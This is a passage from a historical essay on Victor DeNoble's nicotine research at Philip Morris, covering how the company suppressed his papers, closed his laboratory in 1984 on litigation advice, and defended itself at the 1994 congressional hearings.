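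DeNoble agreed that reinforcement is not dependence, but Rowell relied too heavily on the absence of withdrawal symptoms, which is evidence only about physical dependence. Rats that find a mixture more reinforcing may also take more nicotine over time. A short experiment could miss withdrawal that appears only after long access to the drug.

Research on whole smoke gives another reason for caution, because it suggests that experiments with nicotine alone may underestimate the dependence that cigarettes cause. *Chronic exposure to cigarette smoke extract increases nicotine withdrawal symptoms* reports that an extract of smoke made nicotine withdrawal worse, and it cites studies in which rats that inhaled tobacco smoke over long periods became physically dependent. Smoke contains thousands of compounds, so these findings don't show that acetaldehyde is responsible.

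Rowell's view that the Richmond results were not new is also less convincing here than for nicotine alone, because he cited no earlier study of nicotine and acetaldehyde together when he discussed these experiments.

### What later researchers found

Independent researchers have since found some support for the Richmond result, mainly in young rats. Cao, Belluzzi and colleagues (2007) noted in *Acetaldehyde, a Major Constituent of Tobacco Smoke* that in their earlier work, acetaldehyde had made adolescent rats, but not adults, take more nicotine. In the 2007 study, they found that acetaldehyde strengthened other responses to nicotine in both 27-day-old and 90-day-old rats.

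Smith (2015), in *Effects of MAO inhibition and a combination of minor alkaloids*, tested acetaldehyde as part of a mixture of smoke compounds and found that the mixture did not significantly change how reinforcing nicotine was. Smith used only adult rats, so the result agrees with what Cao's group had already found in adults. Hong and colleagues, however, present it as a failure to confirm that acetaldehyde makes rats take more nicotine.

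Later findings may therefore conflict with DeNoble's. He did not give his rats' ages, but some of the laboratory's rats stayed in an experiment for six months to a year, and those must have been adults for most of it. If the rats in the acetaldehyde experiments were also adults, the Richmond laboratory found an effect in adult rats that later researchers did not.

Differences in dose might explain this. According to *Harmane Potentiates Nicotine Reinforcement Through MAO-A Inhibition*, acetaldehyde lost its effect in an earlier study when the doses differed only twofold. Harmane, another compound in smoke, similarly made rats take more nicotine at a dose like the one smokers get, but not at ten times or one-tenth of that dose. If acetaldehyde also works only within a narrow range, an experiment could easily miss the effect. But Sved, Weeks and colleagues (2022) point out in *Monoamine oxidase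 inhibition in cigarette smokers* that the researchers who tested the mixture used various nicotine doses and kept the smoke compounds near the levels expected in smoke. Smith co-authored this review, so it is not an independent assessment of the experiment.

Researchers have proposed an explanation for how acetaldehyde might strengthen nicotine's effect that resembles the alcohol theory that first interested DeNoble. Acetaldehyde reacts with catecholamines and related messengers to form compounds that block monoamine oxidase, or MAO, an enzyme that clears dopamine and other messengers from the brain. Nicotine releases dopamine, so slower clearance might make each dose more rewarding. Brain scans show that smokers have 30 to 40 percent less MAO activity than nonsmokers. In Smith's experiment, a drug that blocks MAO made rats take more nicotine at low doses, the range where DeNoble had found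 his strongest evidence of synergy.

But it is uncertain whether acetaldehyde accounts for much of this in smokers. The compounds it forms seem to block MAO only temporarily, whereas smokers' MAO activity takes weeks to recover after they quit. Sved and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which chemicals in smoke are responsible. They add that MAO must be blocked for a week or more before rats take more nicotine, so short experiments would miss such an effect.

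A little evidence comes from people. Hong and colleagues cite a randomized, double-blind trial in which a method for reducing the acetaldehyde that enters the body had some success in helping smokers quit. They consider acetaldehyde a leading candidate among the compounds that may add to tobacco dependence.

Public health reviewers have sometimes claimed more than the experiments show. The European Commission's *addictiveness and attractiveness of tobacco additives* describes acetaldehyde as enhancing "the addictiveness of nicotine" in animals, although self-administration experiments measure reinforcement, not addiction. Lund and Vedøy (2026), in *What is the Addictive Potential from Vaping?*, cite the animal studies in suggesting one possible reason why cigarettes seem more addictive than e-cigarettes. They also give a simpler explanation, that e-cigarettes generally deliver less nicotine,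 and more slowly.

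## The papers Philip Morris stopped from being published

Philip Morris kept the acetaldehyde research confidential, and DeNoble did not try to publish it. He did try to publish the nicotine research, and at first the company let him. In 1981 he and his colleagues published a paper on the prostration syndrome, Abood's name for the collapse he had discovered in rats given nicotine directly in the brain. In 1982 they published another, in *Psychopharmacology*, on how nicotine in the brain affected rats pressing a lever for food. Neither paper dealt with whether rats would work to get nicotine.

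### Approval and withdrawal in 1983

In the fall of 1982 DeNoble asked for permission to publish his self-administration results. He testified that Dunn or Charles reviewed the manuscript before it went to Osdene, the director of research. He thought that other directors, the vice president for research and finally the legal department in New York also reviewed it. Companies in many industries review their scientists' papers, often to file patents before anyone discloses an invention. Lawyers at a cigarette company also had reason to read a paper about nicotine because an opposing lawyer might one day read it to a jury.

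The company approved the manuscript in January 1983. It let DeNoble submit the paper to *Psychopharmacology* and present a poster at that year's meeting of the American Psychological Association in Anaheim. The journal accepted the paper after peer review and scheduled it for September.

In July, Charles and Osdene told DeNoble to withdraw the paper, and he did. Management also forbade the poster. When he testified two decades later, DeNoble could not recall being given a particular reason, but he thought Charles had told him that the work was sensitive, that managers in New York were worried about the timing, and that the company would try to publish the paper later.

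This reversal is harder to explain than a refusal would have been, because managers had already read the results and cleared them. The company's lawyers had cleared them too, if DeNoble remembered the process correctly. One change was that early in 1983 several lawyers arrived at the laboratory and began copying its documents. Charles and Osdene told DeNoble that the research was being reviewed because the industry faced a threat of litigation. The lawyers stayed for about six months, so they were probably finishing around the time of the withdrawal. The timing suggests a connection, but DeNoble did not testify that anyone told him the lawyers had ordered the withdrawal.

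The company does not seem to have doubted the quality of DeNoble's work. Charles recommended him for promotion in a memo to Osdene on March 1. On August 1, within weeks of the company stopping publication of his most important paper, DeNoble became an associate senior scientist, one step below the top rank for scientists who were not executives.

### Which results the company was willing to release

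The laboratory's other nicotine studies met with different decisions.

| Work | Philip Morris's decision | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Paper describing the prostration syndrome | Allowed it | Appeared in 1981 |
| Paper on the brain sites responsible for the syndrome | Refused permission | Appeared in 1986, without permission |
| Self-administration paper | Approved it, then ordered its withdrawal | The authors withdrew a second version in 1986; an article appeared in 2006 |
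| Self-administration poster | Approved it, then forbade it | DeNoble never presented it in Anaheim |
| Tolerance study | Refused permission | DeNoble and Mele presented it in 1986, without permission |
| Experiments that found no withdrawal effect | Encouraged publication | A 1982 conference abstract appears to cover closely related work |

Industry lawyers explained in writing why two of these studies worried them. SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*, a page on a wiki about corporate influence, quotes a draft report to Philip Morris's in-house lawyers by Patrick Sirridge of Shook, Hardy and Bacon, a law firm that represented tobacco companies. Sirridge wrote that the tolerance study had "undesirable implications for smoking and health litigation." The industry maintained that tolerance is one of the classic criteria for addiction and that nobody had demonstrated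 it for nicotine, but DeNoble and Mele had now done so in the industry's own laboratory.

Sirridge also thought that the research by DeNoble and his colleagues strengthened the case that nicotine is an addictive drug. Proponents of that view argued that smokers adjust their smoking to the level of nicotine in their blood, and he noted that one of the team's studies was consistent with this. The draft is undated, so it is unclear whether this advice led to the withdrawal in July 1983 or came afterward. It does show that the industry's lawyers judged the experiments by their likely effect in court.

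The draft also conflicts with the tobacco companies' later defense that the tolerance results were not new. If other scientists had already demonstrated tolerance to nicotine, as Rowell said, the industry was wrong to claim that nobody had.

The refusal of the brain-sites paper is harder to explain, because its findings concerned balance and dizziness and had little to do with addiction. The company was worried about the FDA and may have become wary of any paper that made nicotine look like a drug with a specific action in the brain. This is a guess, since DeNoble gave no reason for the refusal.

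The company's attitude to the experiments that found no withdrawal effect is easier to understand, because that result helped it keep calling smoking a habit. In his promotion memo, Charles had called this result the most important one for Philip Morris and the industry. He wrote the memo before the company withdrew its approval of the self-administration paper, so managers were already ranking results by their usefulness.

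### How accurate papers can mislead

A company can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose scientists test a drug for three signs of addiction. An addictive drug has an 80 percent chance of showing each sign, and a harmless drug has a 20 percent chance. The tests are independent. Before the experiments, a reader thinks the drug is equally likely to be addictive or harmless.

The scientists find two of the signs but not the third. The probability of these results is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for an addictive drug and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for a harmless one. The results are four times as likely if the drug is addictive, so a reader who sees all three results should be 80 percent confident that it is.

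If the company publishes only the negative result, the reader compares 0.2 with 0.8 and becomes 80 percent confident that the drug is harmless. The scientists did every experiment properly and the published paper is accurate, but the reader's estimate has moved far in the wrong direction.

A reader who knew that the company published only negative results could correct for the missing ones. If the reader also knew that the scientists had run three tests, and saw only one paper, they would infer that the other two tests had come out positive. The laboratory's secrecy made this almost impossible, because outsiders could hardly have known which results were missing.

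The real case was less extreme than the example. Other laboratories were also publishing research on nicotine, so scientists did not have to rely on what Philip Morris released. The company had also at first approved the self-administration paper, which showed that rats would work for nicotine, so it was not following a fixed policy of hiding such results. But by the summer of 1983 it had stopped that paper, and at some point it also refused to release evidence that rats became tolerant to nicotine. The only experiments it encouraged DeNoble to publish were those that found no sign of physical dependence.

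### An agreement with no end date

DeNoble lost his laboratory in April 1984 and took a job at Ayerst Laboratories, a drug company, that September. He still could not publish freely, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined Philip Morris in April 1980. The agreement still applied after he left, and it required him to keep secret any research he developed as an employee unless the company expressly permitted him to disclose it.

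DeNoble contrasted this lifelong obligation with a non-compete clause that ends after a set period. A non-compete clause limits where former employees may work rather than what they may disclose, but a confidentiality agreement could also expire. That would give a company time to use an invention before competitors learned about it, and afterward the scientist would be free to talk. If DeNoble's agreement had lapsed three years after he left, he could have published everything in 1987. Under the agreement he had signed, Philip Morris could still refuse permission to publish long after it had stopped doing the research.

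Philip Morris had evidence that rats will press a lever for nicotine, and the main commercial risk was that courts, regulators and smokers would learn of it. Competitors could not have made a better cigarette just by knowing it. A recipe or manufacturing process, by contrast, may stay valuable for decades, so a company has good reason to keep it secret indefinitely and would be reluctant to share it with employees who could sell it a few years later.

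### The talks and letters of 1985 and 1986

In March 1985 DeNoble wrote to Osdene asking for permission to submit research from his time at Philip Morris to journals, and then telephoned him about it. Osdene replied in May that the company had decided not to give permission.

Early in 1986 DeNoble and Mele sent the brain-sites paper and a self-administration paper to *Psychopharmacology* anyway. DeNoble accepted that companies sometimes hold back research while they develop a product or apply for patents, as drug companies often do. He thought this case was different, since the research had nothing to do with a product and Philip Morris was withholding it only because it disliked the results. He also believed other scientists were still not close to doing such experiments.

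That year the two men also presented Mele's tolerance study in St. Louis, at a meeting of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology. They did not ask for permission. On April 23 Eric Taussig, assistant general counsel of Philip Morris Companies, wrote to DeNoble at his new workplace. Taussig enclosed a copy of the agreement and told him that the talk had breached it and that the company expected him to comply in future. DeNoble said he was afraid because he did not know how far Philip Morris would go to punish him.

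Mele also received a letter that month. SourceWatch describes it as a threat to his job, which is puzzling because he no longer worked for Philip Morris.

When nothing further happened, DeNoble and Mele decided to test the company again. In August they discussed the brain-sites research at the American Psychological Association's convention in Washington, where they saw Frank Ryan, a former colleague still at Philip Morris. Taussig's second letter, dated September 10, came by certified mail. "The Company cannot tolerate this type of conduct," he wrote, and warned that any further breach would "result in action being taken." The government later used the letters in its fraud case against the tobacco companies.

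DeNoble called Taussig and told him two papers were already at a journal. By DeNoble's account, Taussig was furious. DeNoble then called Herbert Barry, the *Psychopharmacology* editor handling the papers, to find out whether they could still be stopped. The brain-sites paper had already gone to press. The self-administration paper had been accepted but had not reached the proof stage, so DeNoble withdrew it.

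DeNoble described this as pulling the same paper for the second time in three years, but there seem to have been two overlapping manuscripts. DeNoble, Mele and Ryan wrote one, whose title refers to the dose of nicotine and the number of lever presses required. Only DeNoble and Mele wrote the 1986 manuscript, whose title refers to the three blocking drugs. The Los Angeles Times also described the 1986 submission as another manuscript. The article published in 2006 covers all of this material, so DeNoble was right that Philip Morris twice kept the central finding out of the journal.

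DeNoble withdrew the paper himself in September 1986 because of two letters and an angry telephone call, so no one from Philip Morris needed to contact the journal.

### What the delay cost

A few scientists outside the company knew about the findings, but other researchers could not cite them, check the methods or build on them. DeNoble had sent a draft to Henningfield at the National Institute on Drug Abuse, and Barry and the journal's reviewers had also read the work. Barry told Deseret News in 1994 that it was highly unusual for authors to withdraw a paper after a journal had accepted it. He had said nothing publicly for eleven years because he considered the matter confidential, and he confirmed the facts only when the FDA and Waxman approached him.

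Henningfield estimated that the field lost at least six years, counting from 1983 to 1989, when Corrigall and Coen published *Nicotine maintains robust self-administration in rats on a limited-access schedule*. They worked at the Addiction Research Foundation in Toronto and published the study in *Psychopharmacology*, the journal that had twice accepted DeNoble's work.

DeNoble's experiment might have been useful to them and others. Henningfield testified that when he began studying smoking in the late 1970s, researchers had no standard way to measure how much nicotine smokers took in. His group used research cigarettes that had been frozen for years, and never knew whether thawing and rehydrating had left them intact. In DeNoble's experiment, a pump delivered a known dose each time a rat pressed the lever. A reliable version of this method would have let other laboratories study the effect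 of dose directly, at least in rats.

The delay also varied by study. The brain-sites paper came out in 1986, so the company delayed it by a few years at most. The acetaldehyde findings, which DeNoble's group had reported inside the company by early 1982, took far longer to reappear. In 2005, independent researchers published their finding that acetaldehyde made adolescent rats take more nicotine. However, Philip Morris had a stronger claim to secrecy here, because its managers had discussed using the acetaldehyde research in a product. By DeNoble's own standard, that is a more acceptable reason to keep results private than disliking what they show.

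In his testimony, DeNoble underestimated how far other researchers had got by 1986. Another group had published a study in 1984 of rats giving themselves nicotine, and Corrigall and Coen's study came out only three years after he and Mele resubmitted their work. DeNoble and Mele's article came out in 2006, in a journal issue with about forty other pieces on nicotine. Several of them reported experiments in which rats or mice gave themselves the drug.

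### The company's answer in 1994

Waxman released the 1983 manuscript on March 31, 1994, and Philip Morris denied that it had suppressed DeNoble's research. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company said that it had never sought an injunction against publication and that DeNoble had published dozens of papers, including five based on his nicotine research at Philip Morris. The company said it knew of one manuscript that he had failed to put through its review process, and that it had told him not to publish until he completed the process.

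The point about injunctions may well be true, but a company does not need a court order to stop an employee from publishing, and in 1986 Taussig's warnings were enough to stop a former employee. The count of five papers is harder to assess. The company did let DeNoble publish some nicotine research. But if its total included the brain-sites paper, it was taking credit for a paper it had refused to allow, which appeared only because the journal had already sent it to press.

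The claim about the review process is the weakest part of the statement. DeNoble put the 1983 manuscript through review, and the company approved it before changing its mind. The claim fits 1986 better, when he submitted two papers without permission. But Osdene had refused his request for permission in 1985, so he had no obvious way to complete the process. Deseret News reported that the company would not comment on the paper Waxman had released.

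Waxman said that Philip Morris owned the research because it owned the laboratory and employed the scientists. He said the company probably had no legal duty to publish the study, but that it had a moral duty to do so.

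## The closure of the laboratory in April 1984 and the reasons given for it

Philip Morris owned both the laboratory and its results, so it could also decide whether the experiments continued. DeNoble gave the fullest account of that decision under oath about twenty years later. Documents from 1983 support parts of it, but his account of the private conversations relies on his memory.

### The briefing in New York and the lawyers' advice

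In the second half of 1982, DeNoble went to corporate headquarters with Osdene, Charles and Dunn to present the laboratory's work. He remembered getting only one question. Ross Millhiser, who DeNoble thought was president or chief executive of Philip Morris USA, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever to get nicotine."

It was a fair question for a businessman to ask. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laboratory has a 10 percent chance of producing something worth $200 million, and that its findings add 3 percentage points to the chance that the company loses $1 billion in court. The expected gain is $20 million and the expected loss is $30 million, before anyone has paid for the rats. When the existing business is very large, even a small legal risk can outweigh a promising research program. (This calculation leaves out the smokers, who might have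 benefited from a safer cigarette.)

The research went on, but early in 1983 the lawyers arrived and spent about six months copying the laboratory's files. Sirridge, the outside lawyer who worried about the tolerance study, wrote his assessment that year. The copy on SourceWatch has no date, but *1980 – 1999 Cigarette Marketers Try to Hold On*, an online exhibit from the Medical University of South Carolina, dates the assessment to July 27, 1983. The company made DeNoble withdraw his paper that same month.

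Sirridge knew that DeNoble and Mele had found no sign of physical dependence, but he called their overall results "extremely unfavorable." Charles had welcomed that finding in March, but Sirridge evidently thought it did not make up for the rest. He also objected to the research itself, writing that from a litigation point of view "the performing and publishing of nicotine related research clearly seems ill advised." Withdrawing the paper stopped its publication, but the experiments continued.

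According to MUSC, lawyers advised the company to end nicotine research on animals immediately, and the laboratory closed within days. The passages MUSC quotes are milder than its account. Its timing is also wrong, because DeNoble was promoted on August 1 and company executives toured a working laboratory in November.

### Plans to move, and a visit from the president

In September 1983 Charles and Osdene talked with DeNoble about moving the acetaldehyde research out of the company's Richmond laboratories. DeNoble heard that the research was very sensitive and that the company did not want people to misinterpret it if it got out. Charles and Osdene considered sending the scientists to a Philip Morris facility in Lausanne, Switzerland, or setting them up at a university. They also proposed firing the scientists and having them open an independent laboratory in Richmond to do the same work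 under contract. None of these plans went ahead.

Two months later, Shep Pollack and Fred Newman visited the laboratory. DeNoble believed that Pollack was then president of Philip Morris USA and that Newman was one of the company's top lawyers. DeNoble and Mele had arranged for Pollack to watch rats press a lever for nicotine.

Pollack asked, "Does this mean that it's addicting?" Newman told DeNoble not to answer, then asked whether a government agency would use the same procedure to demonstrate addiction. DeNoble replied, more carefully, that NIDA would use exactly that procedure to demonstrate abuse liability. Newman said, "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!" and practically pulled Pollack out of the room.

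The research can't have been entirely new to Pollack. DeNoble listed him among the executives at the January 1982 meeting in Richmond about nicotine and acetaldehyde, and thought he might have attended the New York briefing as well. But a direct answer from the company's own expert could have caused trouble later, because if Pollack had ever had to testify, a lawyer could have asked him what DeNoble told him that day.

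In January 1984 the laboratory received instructions to expand. DeNoble did not say who gave them.

### April 5, 1984

At three in the afternoon on April 5, Charles called DeNoble to his office and praised the laboratory's work, then said that Philip Morris was discontinuing animal research immediately. He told DeNoble to turn off the equipment, end the experiments, including those in progress, and kill all the animals. DeNoble testified that he killed the rats. By the next day the company had deactivated the scientists' passes, and they could not get back into the laboratory.

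Researchers routinely kill laboratory rats when an experiment ends, so the order to kill these rats is not in itself a sign of concealment. Stopping experiments halfway through is harder to explain, because finishing them would have cost little compared with what Philip Morris had already spent.

The following week, staff at the research center could not open the laboratory's safe, which held controlled substances. DeNoble knew the combination, so they asked him to come back. When he returned, the equipment, cages, animals and data were gone. Only some tables were left, and cut wires were sticking out of the ceiling.

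The company had emptied the room, but many of the results survived elsewhere. Lawyers had copied the laboratory's documents the year before, and formal reports went to the company's central files. The 1983 annual report, which covered the self-administration and tolerance experiments, later became an exhibit in the government's case against the industry. DeNoble and Mele must have kept some material too, because they submitted two papers and gave two talks in 1986. DrBicuspid's *CDA Presents 2018* (2018), a report on one of DeNoble's lectures, mentions "a stolen drawer" in its headline, but he mentioned no drawer in his sworn account. The losses were probably greatest for the unfinished experiments, whose results had not yet been reported.

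### What happened to the staff

People often say that Philip Morris fired DeNoble. SourceWatch, for example, states that the company fired both him and Mele because of their research. DeNoble's own testimony is more complicated. He said the company gave him three options:

- He could stay in a much lower position. Charles told him he would basically be a janitor.
- He could leave at once with a cash settlement.
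- He could remain on the payroll while he looked for another job.

He chose the third. The company paid for the job search and provided offices in a building across the river, where he thought he and his colleagues might have been the only occupants. He found a position within a week or two but did not start until September. Elsewhere in his testimony he gave April 5 as his last day of employment, but that seems to have been the laboratory's last day.

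"Fired" is therefore inaccurate but close to the truth, because the company abolished the job DeNoble had come to Richmond to do and offered him no comparable one. The 1994 Deseret News report that he "left the company" is also misleading, because it makes his departure sound voluntary. The choices the rest of the staff had are less clear. DeNoble said "we" when he described the offices and the money, but he described the three options as offers made to him.

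### The nicotine research that continued

Charles had announced the end of animal research, not of all nicotine research. When DeNoble joined the psychology group, Frank Gullotta was studying how smoking changed electrical activity in people's brains. Ryan, who studied how people smoked, was still at the company in 1986. In a 1990 memorandum to Charles, Gullotta reported on which nicotine deliveries produced the best responses in smokers.

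Philip Morris also continued biological testing at INBIFO, its overseas research facility. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003), which set out the government's case before trial, cites a January 1994 report from INBIFO to Richmond on how changes in filters and ventilation affected the toxicity of smoke and its tendency to cause mutations. The report did not address whether nicotine was rewarding.

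The company therefore had no general objection to learning about nicotine or to testing smoke for harm. The Richmond work differed in using the government's own method of assessing abuse liability. Recordings of smokers' brain activity might show that nicotine acts on the brain, but Philip Morris could admit that and still call smoking a habit. It was harder to explain why rats would work for nicotine in a test that NIDA used on drugs of abuse.

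### How a lawsuit turns research into evidence

DeNoble recalled that when the laboratory's staff asked why it was closing, they were told that their work was "inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation." He did not say who told them.

The concern makes sense because of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A smoker's lawyers could request a cigarette company's nicotine research, and the company would have to search its files and turn over what it found, except privileged material such as confidential advice from its lawyers. The smoker's lawyers could then question the writers and recipients under oath and read the most damaging passages to a jury.

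An internal report can prove what a company knew, which a published article often can't. Other scientists had published studies of nicotine in rats, but a smoker's lawyer would still have to show that the right people at Philip Morris had read and believed them. The laboratory's 1983 annual report was dated June 1, included a distribution list, and described experiments that the company had paid for and its managers had followed closely. A smoker who can show that a manufacturer knew of a danger and hid it has a stronger case, and may persuade a jury to award punitive damages.

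The government later used another Philip Morris study in this way. In September 1975 Barbro Goodman, a company scientist, reported that people in a test took larger puffs from Marlboro Lights than from regular Marlboros. Regular Marlboro smokers who tried the lighter cigarette took in just as much smoke as from a regular one. Nearly three decades later, the Department of Justice cited the report as evidence that Philip Morris knew its light cigarettes were no less harmful.

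The threat of litigation had brought the lawyers to Richmond, and lawsuits soon followed. On August 1, five days after the date on Sirridge's letter, Rose Cipollone and her husband sued Philip Morris, Liggett and Lorillard in federal court in New Jersey. Cipollone had started smoking in 1942 and had lung cancer. Another New Jersey suit, *Haines v. Liggett Group*, followed in 1984 and also named Philip Morris. In both cases, evidence about addiction would weaken the companies' usual defense that smokers had freely chosen to smoke.

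The Cipollone case went to trial in 1988. That April the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported on old company papers that were proving embarrassing. In one from 1956, Philip Morris's research department told top executives that less carbon monoxide and nicotine meant less harm to the circulatory system. The nicotine analogue program was trying to avoid the same kind of harm more than twenty years later.

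A company that expects a lawsuit generally has a duty to preserve documents that may be relevant, but it usually has no duty to continue an experiment. A company that fears what its scientists will find can therefore legally stop the work before there is a result to disclose. DeNoble's reports were already a problem for Philip Morris, but closing the laboratory prevented him from writing more.

This strategy has limits. Courts can hold manufacturers responsible for dangers they should have known about, even if they avoided looking for them. A decision not to do research may also leave a record. In 1952, a Philip Morris scientist wrote a list that gave low priority to studying whether smoke caused cancer. That list was among the papers the Los Angeles Times described, and it too was an embarrassment 36 years later.

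The companies responded to such evidence in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), arguing that they had concealed nothing about nicotine that others did not know. They also argued that any employees who had called smoking addictive in internal documents were using the word loosely, as government officials had done. That may be a good defense of a careless phrase in a memo, but it is less useful against a controlled experiment with a defined measure and a written conclusion, such as the one in Richmond that found rats became tolerant to nicotine.

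### Was litigation the real reason?

Sirridge's assessment is the strongest support for DeNoble's account because it does not depend on DeNoble's memory. Less than nine months before the company stopped the research, an industry lawyer had advised against performing it, not just publishing it. DeNoble's recollections of the copying in 1983 and of Newman's behavior during the visit also fit this explanation. SourceWatch's *Paul Camille Mele* says that Mele also testified about the nicotine research and the company's efforts to stop him from publishing, but its short summary does not cover the closure.

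Judge Kessler's 2006 findings about the whole industry make DeNoble's explanation more believable. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her as writing that lawyers had directed scientists "as to what research they should and should not undertake." Day on Torts' *Products in the News* quotes her finding that companies suppressed information partly to limit their liability. These passages don't prove DeNoble's explanation, because they describe fifty years of conduct by several companies.

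The company may also have been concerned about the industry's position, not only its own. In the fall of 1983, Philip Morris angered British American Tobacco with a Dutch advertisement pointing out that smokers of a rival cigarette, Barclay, got far more tar and nicotine than the official figures. According to the Department of Justice, Hugh Cullman, the head of Philip Morris's international operations, agreed in a telephone call that October to do nothing more to inform the public about this. Notes of the call include the words "Essential Industry hang together." Cullman had been at DeNoble's Richmond presentation in January 1982. The Barclay dispute had nothing to do with the rat research, but it is an example of a senior Philip Morris executive giving up a commercial advantage for the sake of the industry.

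The government also alleged that the tobacco companies had a "Gentlemen's Agreement" not to do biological research in their own laboratories. If so, closing DeNoble's laboratory would have brought Philip Morris back into compliance. In their post-trial brief, the companies called the government's allegations of suppression false or badly overstated. Philip Morris had run the laboratory for four years, so any such agreement can't have been very effective.

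The main difficulty for the litigation explanation is the January 1984 instruction to expand the laboratory. By then the lawyers had copied the files, Sirridge had given his advice, the Cipollones had sued, and Newman had seen the rats. A company that had already decided the laboratory was too dangerous would not normally make it bigger. Perhaps research managers in Richmond wanted more experiments while lawyers and executives in New York wanted fewer, and the New York side prevailed that spring. This is a guess, though Charles's praise on the day of the closure would fit it. DeNoble may also have misremembered the instruction or taken it to be firmer than it was.

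### Fear of regulation

Newman's outburst about a pharmaceutical company suggests a different worry, that the FDA would start to regulate cigarettes as drugs. His question about government testing suggests the same worry, at least as DeNoble recalled the conversation. The nicotine analogue program increased that risk, because a synthetic substitute for nicotine would have been hard to describe as anything but a drug.

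This fear of the FDA was not new in 1984, though. The analogue program was older than DeNoble's laboratory, and Dunn had already warned colleagues about the agency. DeNoble remembered litigation, rather than regulation, as the reason given for the closure. Fear of the FDA may well have made executives more willing to close the laboratory, but it does not explain why they did so that April. Fears of litigation and regulation also overlapped, because the same reports could help both a smoker's lawyer and a regulator.

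### A move elsewhere

The proposals of September 1983 show that managers still wanted some of the research. But if Philip Morris had closed the Richmond laboratory to move the work, it would presumably have tried to keep the people who knew how to do it. Instead it offered DeNoble a menial job or help in leaving. The company could easily have revived the plan to make the scientists independent contractors in April, since they already lived in Richmond and were about to lose their laboratory, but DeNoble did not mention anyone suggesting it.

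Moving the research would not have solved the legal problem. An outside laboratory would still have had to report its results to Philip Morris, and those reports would have been in the company's files. A foreign laboratory's documents might have been harder for American lawyers to obtain, but not impossible. The Department of Justice cited INBIFO documents from 1982 and 1994 to argue that Philip Morris knew low-tar cigarettes could be more hazardous than they appeared. The proposals to move the research are better evidence of the company's discomfort with it than of a plan that led to the closure.

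### Weak commercial prospects

The laboratory may also have seemed a poor investment. After four years it had one promising analogue, and the supply of new compounds had become unreliable. Even Charles, who had defended the nicotine work in 1980, had not expected it to pay off soon. A company could reasonably have decided to spend its money elsewhere.

Philip Morris may have been losing interest in safer cigarettes more generally. William Farone, its director of applied research, testified in the racketeering case that he had spent about 80 percent of his time there looking for ways to reduce the health risks of smoking. California Healthline's *Former Philip Morris Employee Testifies in DOJ Case That He Researched Safer Cigarettes* dates his time at the company from 1976 to 1984, so he left in the same year as DeNoble, though this could be a coincidence. DeNoble had watched Philip Morris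 abandon research that was making progress, and he concluded that the company was not committed to a safer product.

But a lack of commercial promise does not explain the instruction to expand three months before the closure, or why the company stopped experiments in the middle of an afternoon. Companies often lock employees out when they close a department, to protect equipment and confidential papers, but if the department is only unprofitable, its staff can usually finish their work first.

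Weak commercial prospects probably mattered in combination with the legal risk. In Millhiser's terms, the company might have tolerated considerable danger for an analogue that was almost ready to sell, but it had much less reason to do so for a distant prospect, particularly after smokers began suing again. Of the four explanations, litigation has the best support, because DeNoble remembered hearing that reason and a lawyer had advised in writing against the research the summer before.

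## The 1994 congressional hearings and the federal racketeering case

After DeNoble withdrew his second manuscript in September 1986, most of the Richmond research stayed out of public view until 1994. DuPont Merck, his last employer in the drug industry, dismissed him in about 1992, citing a statistical error in work he said he had never done. He sued, and the company withdrew that reason but let the dismissal stand. By 1994 he was a behavior analyst for the state of Delaware, so retaliation by a tobacco company would probably have harmed his career less than in 1986.

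FDA investigators contacted him in about February 1994. DeNoble testified that he told them he was under a secrecy agreement. In March he nevertheless met members of Waxman's staff, and in early April he met David Kessler, the FDA commissioner, along with a Waxman aide. (The commissioner is not related to Gladys Kessler, the judge who later heard the government's case against the tobacco companies.)

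### The disclosure in March 1994

The FDA was already looking for a way to regulate cigarettes. In February, ABC News had reported that cigarette makers artificially raised nicotine levels. Philip Morris had denied it and sued the network for $10 billion. But the FDA still needed evidence that manufacturers intended cigarettes to affect the body.

Kessler (1994), in *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes*, argued before Waxman's subcommittee on March 25 that nicotine was highly addictive and that companies could set its level in cigarettes as they liked. He relied heavily on patents for the second point, and his charts listed 33, including nine for new chemical variants of nicotine. But a patent does not show that a company uses the invention, and the commissioner admitted that he did not yet have all the evidence he needed to prove intent.

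His prepared statement does not mention the Philip Morris study, but he brought it up during the hearing, apparently without naming the company. Six days later Waxman named Philip Morris and released the 1983 manuscript, along with a letter to DeNoble from Herbert Barry, the journal editor. The Los Angeles Times read the letter as implying that the company had stepped in to prevent publication.

### Seven chief executives under oath

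On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified together before Congress for the first time, and all of them denied that nicotine was addictive. William Campbell, the chief executive of Philip Morris USA, pointed out that more than 40 million Americans had quit smoking and that nobody gets drunk on cigarettes. His second point relied on a definition of addiction that required intoxication. The World Health Organization had dropped that definition thirty years earlier.

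David Kessler had used different criteria in March: compulsive use, a direct effect on the brain, and reinforcement that keeps the behavior going. He also said that about 17 million Americans tried to quit each year and more than 15 million of them failed. His figures and the figure of 40 million former smokers can both be right, because even a low success rate produces many former smokers over decades. The number of former smokers shows that quitting is possible, which nobody disputed, but it doesn't show how hard quitting is.

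Campbell called the hearing "theater bordering on circus." Its most consequential result may have been that the executives reluctantly agreed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills*, to give the subcommittee all their animal research, including notes and internal memoranda. When James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds refused to include trade secrets, he was threatened with a subpoena.

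### Campbell's defense of the company

Campbell devoted one of his six main points to DeNoble's study. He argued that the research did not show addiction and that the company had not suppressed it, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*.

Campbell was right that the manuscript did not conclude that nicotine was addictive. It described nicotine as a weak reinforcer and stated that rats did not become physically dependent after long access to it. Campbell added that the researcher had later classed nicotine with non-addictive reinforcers "such as saccharin and water."

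That comparison is misleading, because scientists use the test to compare drugs with one another, not with everything a rat might want. David Kessler had told the subcommittee that, with very few exceptions, animals give themselves the drugs that are highly addictive in people and not the others.

Campbell also used the paper selectively. The finding about physical dependence that he quoted to Congress came from a manuscript that his own company had kept from being published.

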